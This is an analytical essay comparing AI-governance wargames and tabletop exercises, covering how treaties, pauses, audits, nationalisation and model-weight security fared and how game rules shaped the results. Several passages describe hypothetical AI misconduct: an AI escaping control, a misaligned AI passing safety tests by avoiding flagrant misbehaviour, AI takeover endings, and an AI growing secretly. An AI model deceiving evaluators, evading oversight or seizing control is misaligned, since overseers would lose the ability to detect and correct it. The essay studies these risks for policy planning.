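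Cass-Beggs and da Mota want governments to carry out both the "no regrets" list and the other policies as soon as possible, because AI could advance suddenly and leave no time to catch up. Planners would normally start with the first list and only prepare the rest. Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider the burden of doing both modest compared with the dangers. This is convincing for emergency plans and draft treaties, which take few resources to have ready even if nobody uses them. It is less convincing for policies that conflict. The Stall list includes removing regulatory obstacles to speed up AI adoption, while the Precipice list includes international limits on how much of society to automate. A government can prepare for both futures, but it would need to know which one it was in before fully carrying out either set of policies.

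In making the lists, Cass-Beggs and da Mota also deliberately disregarded whether a policy is politically feasible today, because a shock can quickly change what people will accept, as the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic did. The lists therefore contain policies that might help if enough countries agreed, whether or not Canada could persuade them to.

The main conclusion is that governments must start preparing now for AGI or superintelligence arriving within five years. The workshop is weak evidence for this, because the organisers put superintelligence in three of the five futures. But they also argue, independently of the discussions, that even if the chance were only 5%, the consequences would be so large that having no plan would be irresponsible.

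### Washington and Virginia

Some exercises in the United States have dealt with similar gaps, but with American agencies and companies taking part. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a crisis simulation the think tank held in Washington on 8 April 2025. Players represented American agencies, such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign actors, including China. They received ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI lab might have lost control of a system. Later news added signs of foreign interference, infrastructure weaknesses, and the possibility that China had reached AGI.

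The teams struggled to verify the intelligence, contain the danger and choose a proportionate response. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events, and doubted that anyone could write one that covered them all. The Institute concluded that current crisis responses may not cope with the speed and ambiguity of threats from AI. That is plausible, but the Institute's account describes the teams' questions and not their answers, so readers can't tell which responses worked better.

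The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, held its first exercise on an AI security incident in June 2024. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that more than 50 AI experts met for four hours at Microsoft's offices in Virginia. They came from the US government, foreign governments and companies including Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Palantir. They practised sharing information about current threats. CISA didn't disclose what incident they simulated.

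In *Thoughts*, a commentary on the exercise, Lucas praises CISA's work but finds "information sharing" too broad a problem to be useful. Organisers should ask what each party is missing and why another party would want to provide it. The European sessions were more specific and identified both the missing information (the risks of the developer's model) and a reason to share it (public money).

### Animal campaigners in Warsaw

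In September 2025, Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with the welfare of all sentient beings, ran a game in Warsaw for nineteen leaders of the animal movement. They faced a harder problem, because they wanted to change policy during an AI race without controlling any of the governments or companies in it. Sentient Futures wanted to know whether the movement's usual strategies would still work. It had first run the AI Futures Project's game unchanged, then tested a version about animals at another event and revised that version for Warsaw. The Warsaw game lasted three hours and had four rounds, with players representing governments, AI companies, meat producers, makers of alternative proteins, funders, the media and animal advocates.

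The scenario began in January 2029, when China was introducing "Golden Wing" at home and in parts of Africa. Golden Wing is a fictional system that uses AI to manage caged chickens. American companies reached AGI after the second round.

Advocates ran huge campaigns against Golden Wing in several African regions, but consumers mostly kept buying the chicken because it was cheap and easy to get. The European Union blocked the imports on regulatory grounds, and China then offered a cage-free version to get into the market. This happened only once, but it suggests that a large market's import rules may help animals even when public campaigns don't.

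In one exercise, vegan employees at a major AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in animal farming. The strike worked briefly, but then the company reached AGI and no longer needed them, and the US government ordered it to fire them. Pressure from employees may therefore be strongest before AI can do their jobs, so campaigners who want to use that pressure would have to do so before then.

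Funding also proved insecure in the exercise. Sympathetic employees at AI companies became very rich and gave the movement hundreds of millions of dollars, but the US government later revoked some organisations' nonprofit status. A coalition that animal groups had formed early helped them get through the loss of funding.

In the first round, the United States had banned cultivated meat, which producers grow from animal cells. Other governments invested in alternative proteins, mainly because they worried about food supplies in a war. This helped animals without anyone having to be persuaded to care about them. Otherwise, food security and the rivalry between the United States and China repeatedly took priority over animal welfare. An agreement to pause AI development soon collapsed, and by the last round a third world war seemed close.

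Animal advocates also played the governments that ignored them, so the result can't be explained by players not caring about animals. The players may have portrayed great powers realistically, or they may have shared a pessimistic view of them. Campaigns had little time to take effect, and one player said afterwards that the animal organisations were badly underprepared. The earlier animal version also ended with escalation between the United States and China, but both games took their structure from one that usually produces a race. If the organisers ran the game again, they would make players spend more of their actions on animals and fewer on the AI race.

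### Governing without a leading AI company

Germany, France, the Netherlands and Canada have far more power than an animal charity, but they too depend on decisions made elsewhere. The FlowGPT scenario may give officials more leverage than they would have in reality, because their government has funded the developer and can threaten to stop. It would have less leverage over an American company, unless that company badly wanted to sell in Europe. RAND's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* finds that Europe has limited leverage in the supply of AI, and that some European governments follow the most advanced systems much more closely than others do.

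Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, want the EU to invest in AI for cyber defence and depend less on the leading American models. Grimm, by contrast, argues in *Getting frontier access* that Europe should make sure its governments can use those models. He thinks relying on weaker European ones would soon be like staffing a government with "middling interns" while America and China deploy millions of AI agents. Buying American AI is faster, but the supplier or the US government could cut off access. Building European AI reduces that risk but could leave governments with worse defences for years. The FlowGPT exercise suggests that even a government with its own AI company may not know how dangerous the company's model is.

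Access to information depends on more than where a company is based. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute was the only government organisation outside the United States given access to test it. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement. It has £360 million in government funding, while its American counterpart will receive about $10 million this year.

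CEPA's *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion* attributes the difference to Britain's secure testing processes and close relationship with the United States. The EU has legal authority over AI but no testing body that companies and security agencies trust in the same way. Founding an institute isn't enough. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* lists the EU, France and Canada among the founding members of an international network of AI safety institutes in 2024, and none of them had the same access to Mythos as Britain. Germany has since set up an institute too. To meet the European players' request for independent evaluators, a government therefore has to hire the experts and persuade foreign companies to let them in.

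AI experts are also expensive to hire. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness*, a set of policies meant to suit Europe in any AI future, recommends paying government AI experts nearly as much as companies do, because all its other proposals need such people. CIGI's "no regrets" list focuses more on international cooperation than on building a government's own technical staff. A smaller country probably needs both, since it can't check an agreement on AI without people who understand the models.

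Allies can help with testing, intelligence and negotiations, but they have their own interests. CERRE's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026) notes that the United States and Europe coordinated only to a limited extent on AI and security, even under President Biden. The United States pressed the Netherlands to stop exporting advanced chipmaking machines to China, although ASML, the Dutch company that makes them, objected. The AI powers need these machines, but that need also exposes the Netherlands to their pressure.

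In April 2026, Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the country would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). These countries could share the cost of testing and ask companies for access together. A company would find it harder to refuse several large markets than one.

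They could also draft agreements for the United States and China to join later, as Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) describes global coordination as close to impossible at present and advises states to prepare for the opening that an AI crisis might create. Officials in the European exercises likewise saw the crisis as a chance to get money and political support for lasting reforms. But a draft is only useful if the great powers want it when the crisis comes, and in the Optimal China game the United States did not.

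## Which goals held up in several exercises, and which failed?

We can judge a policy goal in an exercise by whether the players chose it, whether it stayed in place, and whether the run ended better because of it. A goal can pass one of these tests and fail another. In one of the AI 2027 games, the American and Chinese governments kept to an agreed limit on computing power for a couple of years, but it made the world hardly any safer. The limit would count as a success if we looked only at what the players chose.

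The "Day After AGI" exercises can show what players advise but not whether the advice would have worked, because RAND writes both turns beforehand. The same is true of the European cabinet exercises and of the Ottawa workshop, which had no opposing teams.

Intelligence Rising and the AI 2027 games provide some evidence on all three questions, because other players can break an agreement or steal a model, and most runs reach an ending. The evidence about endings is the weakest, because it consists of what facilitators and a few players remember.

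### Which futures players faced

Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe five paths that AI could take between now and 2030. It could stall near today's level, advance for a while and then plateau, or keep advancing fast. It could also accelerate until it matches people at most or all mental work, or go on from there to superintelligence. Nearly all the exercises that follow AI over time use one of the faster paths.

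| Exercise | Speed | Alignment | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | The most advanced AI arrives after several two-year turns | A dice roll decides whether each finished system is safe | An American and a Chinese bloc |
| AI 2027 games | Superintelligence arrives within about a year | Dice or the AI player decide | Usually one American company, with rivals close behind |
| "Day After AGI" in the US | A crisis breaks out 12 to 18 months from now | AI escapes control in Robot Insurgency; the danger in Viral Uplift is what people do with it | The US or China, depending on the scenario |
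| European cabinets | One cyber crisis in two turns | Criminals misuse an AI that works as they want | A developer with state funding, then an open-weight rival too |
| Ottawa workshop | Anything from a stall to superintelligence by 2030 | People can control AI in four futures but not in the fifth | Many developers, a few, or one |

The exercises barely covered slow AI progress. The Ottawa participants discussed a stall, but no published account describes a game in which opposing teams had to play through one. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think a stall is unlikely and suggest that causing one might take something like a worldwide cyber disaster. Even then, they would expect years of upheaval as people put existing AI to use, much as the effects of electricity took time to spread.

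The gap matters most for goals that take a long time to achieve. If AI developed slowly, inspectors would have time to learn their job and courts to settle who is liable for what. Treaties failed in games that gave negotiators about a decade at most, and players acting as governments spent much of that decade on other problems. Those failures are weak evidence about how a treaty with 20 years to mature would fare.

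In several games the AI was safe, usually because of a lucky roll or the AI player's decision. Someone still had to command it, and in one AI 2027 game the US President used it to become a dictator. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend checks on power inside companies, so that a chief executive and a few allies can't take control of the AI; inside countries, against a political or military leader; and between countries. The published accounts don't describe a game in which players set up such checks and then tried to get around them. If alignment turns out to be easy, these checks may be the most important goals.

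Games with several equally strong companies also seem to be rare. In one AI 2027 game, the leading company's AIs made up about 20% of all AIs at first and more than half at one point. The five largest groups of AIs had roughly 90% of the world's computing power. The AI Futures Project's scenario with two rivals a month behind OpenBrain is a written story, so no player had to decide whether to slow down with rivals so close.

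### The goals compared

In the table below, "wanted" means players asked for something in a discussion where nobody opposed them and without having to give anything up. "Not tested" means the published accounts don't show players trying to achieve the goal.

| Goal | Intelligence Rising | AI 2027 games | "Day After AGI" in the US | European cabinets and Ottawa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government ability to assess advanced AI | Players rarely made audits a priority | Not tested for governments; companies' tests missed a misaligned AI in one game | Wanted in Two Moonshots and Robot Insurgency | Wanted by all three cabinets |
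| Security of model weights | Thefts were common and disrupted endings | Not tested in the original version, which opens after a theft | Not tested | Not tested |
| Government–company arrangements, up to nationalisation | Easy for China; mostly a partnership in the US; nationalisation seemed to help | Presidents and company heads struggled for control | A framework for working together was wanted | Cabinets wanted information in return for public money |
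| Verified US–China agreement | Rare, late and usually broken | Rarely reached in time; games that began with an informal agreement went better on average | Some players wanted an understanding; nobody played China | Not tested; the Ottawa report recommends preparing one |
| Pause in AI development | Early pauses often led to better endings | One early pause worked; shutdowns after a disaster usually came too late | Not tested | Not tested; the Ottawa report recommends preparing for one |
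| Shared safety research | Some teams managed it; hard to organise at the last moment | Not tested separately | Not tested | Not tested |
| Limits on chips or computing power | Slowed AI, but came with conflict | Lasted a couple of years in one game and achieved little | Not tested | Not tested |
| Voluntary restraint by companies | No team held back a finished system | Company heads rejected a pause in one game | Not tested | Not tested |
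| Coordination with allies | Not tested; no allied government played | Europe and others failed to stop a US–China carve-up in one game | Wanted in all runs of Robot Insurgency | Wanted, but negotiations were too slow |

The right-hand half of the table mostly lists wishes. Voluntary restraint, the security of model weights and shared safety research hardly appear there, partly because nobody in those exercises played an AI company or a rival government. The left-hand half has more failures, but only because players in those exercises could fail.

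### The most common request

Players' most common goal across settings was for governments to be able to assess advanced AI. It came up in RAND's Two Moonshots and Robot Insurgency and in all three European cabinets, so both Americans and Europeans wanted it, in quite different crises. Girven puts credible technical verification first among the themes of Two Moonshots. But all these exercises used the same method, and each crisis involved a claim or an attack that the players couldn't check.

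The request covers several jobs. A laboratory that tests new models before release could judge a company's claim to have AGI, or the dangers of a model like FlowGPT. Finding out who released the agents in Robot Insurgency would take investigators who can get data from the owners of infected networks and study a captured copy within days. A government could easily set up only the laboratory and wrongly assume it had met the whole request.

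Players were less keen on assessment when it used up a limited action. In Intelligence Rising, governments rarely used one of their two actions to audit a company. They may have thought that audits wouldn't work, but they were also busy with unemployment, elections and Taiwan. Real governments also struggle to find time for problems that aren't yet urgent.

There is also little evidence that assessment improves how a game ends. In the Optimal China game, the companies missed a misaligned AI because their tests mainly covered flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI avoided. A government laboratory using the same tests would have cleared it too. One player thought that good tests for persuasion and power-seeking barely exist, because realistic situations for observing them are hard to build. So a government would need to fund research on new tests as well as hire people to run the existing ones.

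### The clearest failure

Voluntary restraint by companies failed wherever players could try it. In the 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied, no team held back a finished system because of imminent safety concerns. In one AI 2027 game, company heads rejected their own AIs' advice to pause. The strike in the Warsaw game worked only until AGI made the strikers unnecessary.

The best-known example of restraint comes from a written story, the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, in which OpenBrain learns that its most capable model is misaligned and shuts it down. That decision was scripted, so it isn't evidence of what players or companies would do. But OpenBrain knew that its model was misaligned, whereas players in Intelligence Rising went ahead when the outcome depended on a dice roll and could hope it would be good. A company might hold back more readily if it had proof of misalignment.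 No published run seems to have given a leading company clear proof while a rival was close behind, and that would be fairly easy to test.

The early joint pauses in Intelligence Rising went better, but these games provide no evidence for a policy that relies on one company to stop alone at the last step.

### Goals that depended on who led, or on the technology

A pause worked in the game where the American government wanted one, but never came about in the game where only China did. Because the bargaining logic behind this doesn't depend on which country leads, an American government that wanted a pause would probably have the same difficulty if China were ahead.

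Who could take charge of the companies also varied by country. Nationalisation changed little in China, while American teams mostly settled for a partnership that let the company decide whether to deploy. Only nationalisation reliably moved that decision to the government, though it is often treated as a stronger version of information-sharing or partnership. Whether the government then made a better decision depended on the race with the other country.

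The value of securing model weights depends on how hard alignment is. In the earlier invented example, a finished system has an 80% chance of being safe, and the chance of a good ending falls to 64% if a thief deploys a second one. Preventing the theft raises it back to 80%. But a rival that can't steal the model may attack instead, as runners-up did in quite a few games. If that happens 20% of the time and always ends badly, the chance of a good ending falls back to 64% (80% × 0.8).

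Now suppose alignment is easy and each system has a 99% chance of being safe. The chance that two systems are both safe is then about 98%, so preventing the theft improves the odds by one percentage point, and even a small extra risk of war outweighs that. Security has other benefits, such as keeping a model from criminals, but the calculation suggests that it helps most when alignment is hard and the side that is behind has some reason not to panic. Stronger security without any assurance to the rival could make an attack more likely.

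The effects of chip limits depended on whether both sides had accepted them. The American export ban in the Paris game raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan. A limit that both governments accepted in an AI 2027 game didn't lead to war, but it restricted useful research along with dangerous research. Both kinds of limit can give players more time, but the players who gained it had either lost the trust they needed to use it or had no good plan for it.

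### Why people can want an agreement and still not get one

Verified agreements between the United States and China had support in most of the exercises but mostly failed in the games. Many supporters wanted an agreement that everybody would keep, but a government can sincerely want that and still be tempted to cheat.

An example with invented figures shows the temptation to cheat. Suppose keeping an agreement is worth 50 points to each government. Cheating is worth 80 points if the government isn't caught in time, but only 20 if it is, because the other side then starts racing again and trust is gone. If inspectors have a 50% chance of catching a cheat in time, cheating is worth 50 points on average (half of 80 plus half of 20), the same as keeping the agreement. If the chance is higher than 50%, keeping the agreement is worth more.

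Successful cheating is worth more near the end of a race, because the prize is only a few months away. If it is worth 95 points, inspectors need a 60% chance of catching a cheat in time to make honesty the better choice, and they have less time to do it. An inspection system that was good enough when the governments signed can therefore become too weak even if nobody changes it. Suspicion further weakens the reason to comply, because a government that expects the other side to cheat no longer expects 50 points from keeping its own word. This fits Intelligence Rising, where late treaties usually broke.

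In both RAND's exercises and the AI 2027 games, support for an agreement was greatest after an AI had escaped, when an agreement could do the least good.

Governments can avoid this only by preparing an agreement before most people want one. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend that all governments start on the building blocks of an agreement now, alongside their national AI programmes. They suggest that, in the meantime, governments consider rules to keep sabotage and retaliation limited and predictable, so that a clash over AI is less likely to escalate suddenly. They cite a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in which rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to dominate AI. Runners-up in Intelligence Rising attacked without any such rules. I doubt that agreed limits would have contained the fighting, because a team that expects to lose everything has little reason to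 keep to them.

An agreement also needs a way to end. Cass-Beggs and da Mota want nobody to build AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has found the risk tolerable. Scientists would estimate a proposed system's benefits and risks, and a political process, ideally with input from citizens, would decide how much risk is acceptable. Without such a process, a pause lasts until a government loses patience or is replaced, as in the AI 2027 game with limits on computing power.

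### A meeting without a game

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) offers a useful comparison because it reports on an ordinary policy meeting, in which nobody played a role. The federation, a Washington think tank, held the meeting at the US Capitol on 18 September 2025 with the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI and helped fund the event. About 80 people from government, national security, universities, industry and civil society attended, including two members of Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu. They heard panels and discussed what the US government could do.

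Afterwards, the federation listed six options for the government:

- define advanced AI by what it can do, such as automating research, and agree on warning signs that it is getting close
- build the capacity to test AI independently and set safety standards
- plan for crises and hold regular wargames
- set up trusted channels through which AI companies can report incidents and new risks
- create a coordination hub, modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center
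- work more closely with allies, especially those in the AI supply chain

Players in the "Day After" exercises also asked for most of the items on this list, including independent testing, crisis plans, information from companies and help from allies. Definitions of AGI also caused trouble in Two Moonshots. The hub goes a little further than what players requested, but it responds to the same complaint that no one in government has a full view of the situation.

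The overlap makes it less likely that role-play alone produced the players' requests. But RAND experts attended the meeting and many of the same ideas circulate in Washington, so it isn't independent confirmation. If 80 people can produce nearly the same list in a day, two-hour role-plays may not add much to our knowledge of what officials want. They can still reveal practical details, such as when one Robot Insurgency group realised that the AI would probably have compromised the phone network. They also give officials practice, which the Federation of American Scientists also values.

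None of the six options is a verified agreement with China, a pause, or better security for model weights. Participants may not have rejected these measures, since the organisers asked for "no-regrets" actions, which rules out anything with serious drawbacks if the danger turns out to be small, such as a pause. But the games suggest that preparations may not be enough. A government could carry out all six options and still end up in a race that neither side was willing to stop.

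The meeting and the games produced different conclusions about government control of AI. Panelists doubted that the United States should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". The original project was secret, centralised and run by the government, while AI research is largely open, global and private, so they thought a state-led effort to build AGI would be infeasible and might backfire. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that nationalisation was the best way to solve the coordination problem in Intelligence Rising, although American players had trouble carrying it out. The main disagreement is over whether a takeover would help if a government managed it. The panelists could not test this, and in the games the answer depended a good deal on whether an agreement with the rival state followed.

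The panelists also questioned how most exercises portray China. Two Moonshots opens with a Chinese programme to reach AGI within a year. According to the Federation of American Scientists, participants thought that AGI played a smaller part in China's actual strategy, which emphasises spreading AI through existing industries such as manufacturing and health care. They thought competing companies were driving the race more than governments were, although they saw signs of growing concern about advanced AI among Chinese leaders.

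No published run seems to have portrayed a China that cares more about using AI widely than about reaching AGI first. Such a China might readily accept limits on the most advanced systems if it could keep using ordinary AI in its factories and hospitals. It would find chip limits harder to accept, because a chip shortage would hurt those factories and hospitals too. An American government that wanted a pause would have to start by restraining its own companies, which would still be racing one another whatever Beijing agreed to.

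## How much did the rules of the games produce their lessons?

Organisers shape a game's result before anyone plays. Besides how to portray China, they decide how fast AI advances, who takes part, what counts as winning, and how to determine whether an AI is safe. One stated purpose of Intelligence Rising is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and its rules already reflect some of the alarm about runaway competition. Axios wrote in March 2025 that the game "validates growing alarm" about such competition, but a game can do that only where players were free to act differently.

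### Slow governments and fast companies

Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies race ahead and create problems for governments unless the governments act early. This design therefore partly produced the finding that regulation came late.

The limit of two actions per turn produced much of this lesson, because two new concerns can use up both of a government's actions. With a third action, the same players might also have passed a law on more advanced AI.

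The rules still allowed a government to spend its first turns on regulation, before the concerns piled up. Most governments didn't, and some that did later turned to other goals. This part of the result comes from the players' choices, although they chose under a shortage the designers had deliberately created.

The designers also made AI progress faster than their own median estimates. They wanted players to take seriously that AI might advance sooner than expected, and a short timeline kept the politics familiar. To their chagrin, the faster timeline proved surprisingly accurate. A lesson built into a game can still be true, but the evidence for it has to come from outside the game. To show that regulation is slow, Gruetzemacher and colleagues point to cars, which were regulated for about a century before death rates began to bottom out, and to social media, which went unregulated for more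 than a decade. These cases are better evidence than the 43 games, because the games gave the companies a head start.

Another of the study's main insights is that very few companies and states have the power to steer AI. The designers had seen top researchers gather at DeepMind in 2019 and attract more researchers, and they used AI talent to represent this in the game. Players could not have found that power was more widely spread, because nobody plays a start-up and start-ups appear only as occasional shocks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list this as a limitation, since small start-ups were producing some of the best AI at the time.

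The effect of losing Taiwan's chip factories depended on how soon new factories in Arizona could replace them. In the games, the Arizona factories would be producing chips by 2026 or 2027, but by the time of the study, delays had pushed the expected date to 2028. The planned factories would also have much less capacity than the Taiwanese ones. With a later date, an invasion would have set Western companies back further and might have nearly stopped AI development for a while.

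### One unsafe system spoils the ending

In Intelligence Rising, each team that deploys a system makes its own safety roll, and a single failure spoils the ending. The risk therefore grows with the number of teams that deploy, even if all of them are equally careful. If each system has a 70% chance of being safe, the chance of a safe ending is 70% with one team, 49% with two (0.7 × 0.7) and 34% with three. Teams in the 43 games often finished at the same time, so this rule probably affected many endings.

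Races also change players' behaviour by making teams hurry. Suppose a team with no rival takes its time and reaches a 70% chance of a safe outcome, while two racing teams skip safety research and reach only 50% each. The chance that the game ends safely falls from 70% to 25%. Two unhurried teams would have a 49% chance, so 21 of the 45 percentage points lost come from rolling twice and 24 come from haste. Someone who looked only at the endings would attribute all 45 to the players' recklessness.

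Leading AI companies use similar methods and hire one another's researchers, so their systems may all be safe or all be unsafe, depending on whether those methods are good enough. A single roll for all teams would represent this better than separate rolls, which make sense if the systems would fail for unrelated reasons. With a single roll, the number of teams would no longer affect the odds of an unsafe system.

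A shared roll makes the most sense when one team has stolen another's finished model. An exact copy has the same aims as the original, so a separate roll overstates how much the theft adds to the risk of misalignment. The thief might still retrain the model carelessly or use it for something more dangerous.

The rule that one failure is enough for a bad ending matters even more than the separate rolls. It assumes that safe AIs can't stop an unsafe one. If a single safe AI could contain all the others, adding teams would improve the odds, because it would raise the chance that at least one succeeds. The table shows the chance of a good ending under four possible rules, if each system has a 70% chance of being safe.

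| Teams that deploy | Separate rolls, one failure is enough | Half linked, one failure is enough | One shared roll | Separate rolls, one safe AI is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Two | 49% | 60% | 70% | 91% |
| Three | 34% | 52% | 70% | 97% |

"Half linked" means that a shared roll is used half the time and separate rolls the other half. Nobody knows which column is closest to the truth. The last column is probably too optimistic, since a safe AI might be weaker than the unsafe one or arrive too late. But players who ran the same race under that rule would conclude that competition makes the world safer.

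The actual endings won't have matched the first column exactly, because the facilitators differed somewhat in how they decided whether an AI was safe. The safety roll explains only some of the bad endings. It doesn't explain why teams raced or broke treaties, or why quite a few games ended with an attack by the runner-up.

### Playing to win

The safety roll and the victory conditions give players opposing incentives. When a team has a finished system and a rival is about to deploy, the world has a 70% chance of surviving if the team waits and a 49% chance if it deploys too. Players who cared only about survival would wait, but players who wanted to win would deploy, because waiting lets the rival win. No team in the 43 games held back, as we would expect from people trying to win under these rules.

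Designers disagree about whether such a game should have winners. In D. Scott Phoenix's game The Endgame, about 40 people play roles including OpenAI, the Chinese government, investors and the public over three rounds. Phoenix tested it in Berkeley before presenting it to AI executives at a conference. In *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, a game designer who attended the test considers how to build a fuller version. To the designer, ordinary victory conditions, such as controlling a certain share of the world's data centres, seem absurd when the AI could kill everyone.

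The essay offers two alternatives. Each group could have its own detailed conditions for winning, and everyone else would lose if the AI met its conditions. The other players would then have to work together to hold the AI back while still competing with one another. Or the game could have no winners, and the organisers would see what happens. The designer finds this second option more "scientific" but thinks people won't enjoy the game without something to win.

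A game without winners is better for testing policy goals, but its results depend more on what players believe about the people they portray. In one of the AI Futures Project's games, the players portraying company heads refused to pause, although there was no prize for winning. But a player who expects real executives to be reckless will portray them that way.

Organisers could also state in advance how much each actor values a safe world in which somebody else wins. Suppose a win is worth 100 points, even if two teams share it, and a catastrophe is worth nothing. With the same 70% chances, deploying alongside a rival is worth 49 points on average. Waiting is worth 70% of the value of a safe defeat, so a team should wait if it values a safe defeat at more than 70 points. A Chinese or American government that fears permanent domination might value it well below 70. Stating the number would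 let outsiders argue about it, which they can't do when each player silently picks one.

*AGI multi agent alignment simulation* shows how much scoring weights can affect players' behavior. In this computer simulation, AI models play four AI companies, with Claude as Anthropic, GPT as OpenAI, Gemini as Google DeepMind and DeepSeek's model as DeepSeek. The companies compete for computing power, money and influence, and their scores combine these resources with a rating of their conduct by a jury of AI models. The players bought more computing power and invested more when the researchers gave more weight to resources, and they communicated more honestly and showed more restraint when conduct counted for more. AI models may follow a scoring rule more closely than people do, and each run lasted only three turns. Still, designers can speed up or slow down such a race by changing one weight, so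 it would be unwise to draw conclusions about human nature from it.

### Who gets a seat

A role affects how people interpret facts as well as what they want. Avin and colleagues cite experiments in which people with the same data made different forecasts depending on their role, and in which role-players read the same briefing in ways that favoured their own side. Players assigned to a Chinese team will therefore tend to see American moves as threatening. That reaction may be realistic, but it results partly from being assigned the role.

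One of the early free-form games had only three players, the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. In its story, unemployment had reached 17.1% by 2035, but most people were content because of a universal basic income and other services. Someone had developed AGI, and sources' estimates of the chance that it was safe ranged from 25% to 75%. China was preparing to build a small city on Mars. No player ran an AI company, so nobody had to choose between safety and market share, and the facilitator decided how fast the technology advanced. This was a single game, but its story had little in common with the usual AI race.

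In the first structured version of Intelligence Rising, each of the eight players had a named job. Tencent and Alphabet, for example, each had a chief executive and a separate head of AI research. Avin and colleagues saw several kinds of stable alliances, including between governments and between the heads of rival laboratories. In the later games, blocs usually formed along national lines. This may be because the rivalry between the two countries felt stronger by then, or because players saw themselves more as team members than as individuals with their own interests, but the published accounts don't show which.

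Players may also pay more attention to safety when one of them represents it. The *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise* from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance lists a leading AI company's managers and its safety team as separate roles, so a player on the safety team has good reason to object to a risky launch. In Intelligence Rising, anyone who wanted to object had to persuade teammates who were also trying to win.

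The Endgame originally included the European Union, but its players found little to do, and Phoenix removed the role. They may have had little to do only because the game gave influence to those who build AI or can go to war over it, so the result may not be evidence about Europe itself. Intelligence Rising's designers dropped minor actors for a similar reason. As a result, neither game can show whether Europe could gain influence by controlling access to its market or to the Dutch machines that chipmakers need.

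Limiting the game to two states also affects the chances of war. The United States and China went to war early in the Berkeley test. The essay suggests that having only two powers may presuppose conflict between them, and favours a small group of powers with shifting alliances. If Russia, the Gulf states and the European Union were also in the game, a losing power could seek allies before attacking anyone. But more powers could also start more wars, so this would need testing.

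The public's influence depended just as much on the design. In Berkeley, the three people playing the public only complained for two rounds, then attempted something like a coup against the US government, but the game ended before the outcome was decided. The public usually achieves little in the AI Futures Project's standard game too. The essay suggests giving the role to a large number of spectators, who could vote, found companies or join movements. If politicians needed those votes to stay in office, they might regulate earlier than they do in either game.

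### When the story opens, and what the AI wants

The AI Futures Project's games begin so late that some goals have almost no chance. The scenario at the Montréal event starts in January 2028, with an AI that works like a remote employee and writes code as well as the company's best engineers. Progress then accelerates. The game that tested a cautious China began about nine months before superintelligence. A treaty that takes a year to negotiate would fail in such a game, however skilful the diplomats are.

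The late opening explains why agreements fail in the shorter game, but treaties also came late in Intelligence Rising, where players had eight years, divided into two-year turns, and still started talking near the end. The speed of AI progress and the limit on actions may explain some of that delay, and the rest seems to come from the players' own choices.

How often an AI takes over in these games depends on how the organisers choose its aims. Suppose, with invented figures, that humans hand control to the AIs in every game and a random draw makes the AIs misaligned half the time. About half the games will then end in a takeover, but that figure comes from the draw and is not evidence about real AI. The players choose to hand over control without knowing the result of the draw, and that choice would be worth recording even in games where the AI turns out to be friendly.

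The AI's abilities are a design choice too. In the Berkeley test, players weren't sure whether the AI team represented an independent superintelligence or people misusing a powerful model. The essay proposes a version in which the AI grows slowly and secretly at first and is nearly unstoppable by the time it reaches a high level. The designer thinks an even contest from the first turn would be "boring and unhelpful". Such a threat may well be more realistic, but if players lose to it and conclude that the world must act early, they have learned a lesson that the designer already believed and built into the rules.

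Secrecy makes trust harder in Intelligence Rising, where a government that signs a treaty can't tell whether a quiet rival is secretly breaking it. The AI companies in the computer simulation always told the truth about their actions and could message one another, and runs with messages scored higher on general prosperity. The simulation paper also cites an experiment by Madmoun and Lahlou in which a simple communication channel raised cooperation among AI models from 0% to 96.7%. People in Intelligence Rising could talk freely and still often failed to agree, so talking is not enough when the other side may be hiding something.

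The RAND exercises rely less on chance. In Robot Insurgency, the second turn was fixed so that an early response could not succeed, and the prepared courses of action may also have limited what players proposed. RAND could test whether they did by giving some committees the usual list and others no list.

### Rulings made in a hurry

Rules can't cover everything players think of, so someone has to decide what happens when a team tries something new. The Endgame left nearly all of these decisions to the game master. Teams had no budget or fixed number of actions, and players didn't know what the game master would allow. In the essay's example, it was unclear whether a team could build chip factories in the Texas desert and do something else in the same turn. A cautious player might not try, while a bold one might get the factories without giving up anything else.

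The essay proposes limiting what teams can do by five resources: chip fabrication, infrastructure, computing power, talent and capital. This would make rulings more predictable, but someone would still have to decide how much talent a new model needs and how long a factory takes to build. Those figures could determine the outcome of the race as much as a game master's opinion could.

The player who complained about hurried rulings in one of the AI Futures Project's games, which took more than six hours, had the same complaint about The Endgame, which took an hour and a half. The extra time evidently didn't solve the problem for this player, who thought they had learned about as much from the shorter game.

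Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that Intelligence Rising's facilitators may push the story in particular directions, knowingly or not. The team also recruited new facilitators through its own professional networks. A facilitator with a different view of China or of AI companies would probably have allowed different things to happen.

Designers can reduce this problem in several ways. Larger wargames often use a "white cell", one or more people whose only role is to judge the results of actions. After the early role-plays, facilitators revealed what had been secret and asked players to record any rulings they disagreed with. If experts on cyber operations often objected to how easily a theft succeeded, the designers could change the odds. Publishing the objections would also help readers judge the game's results.

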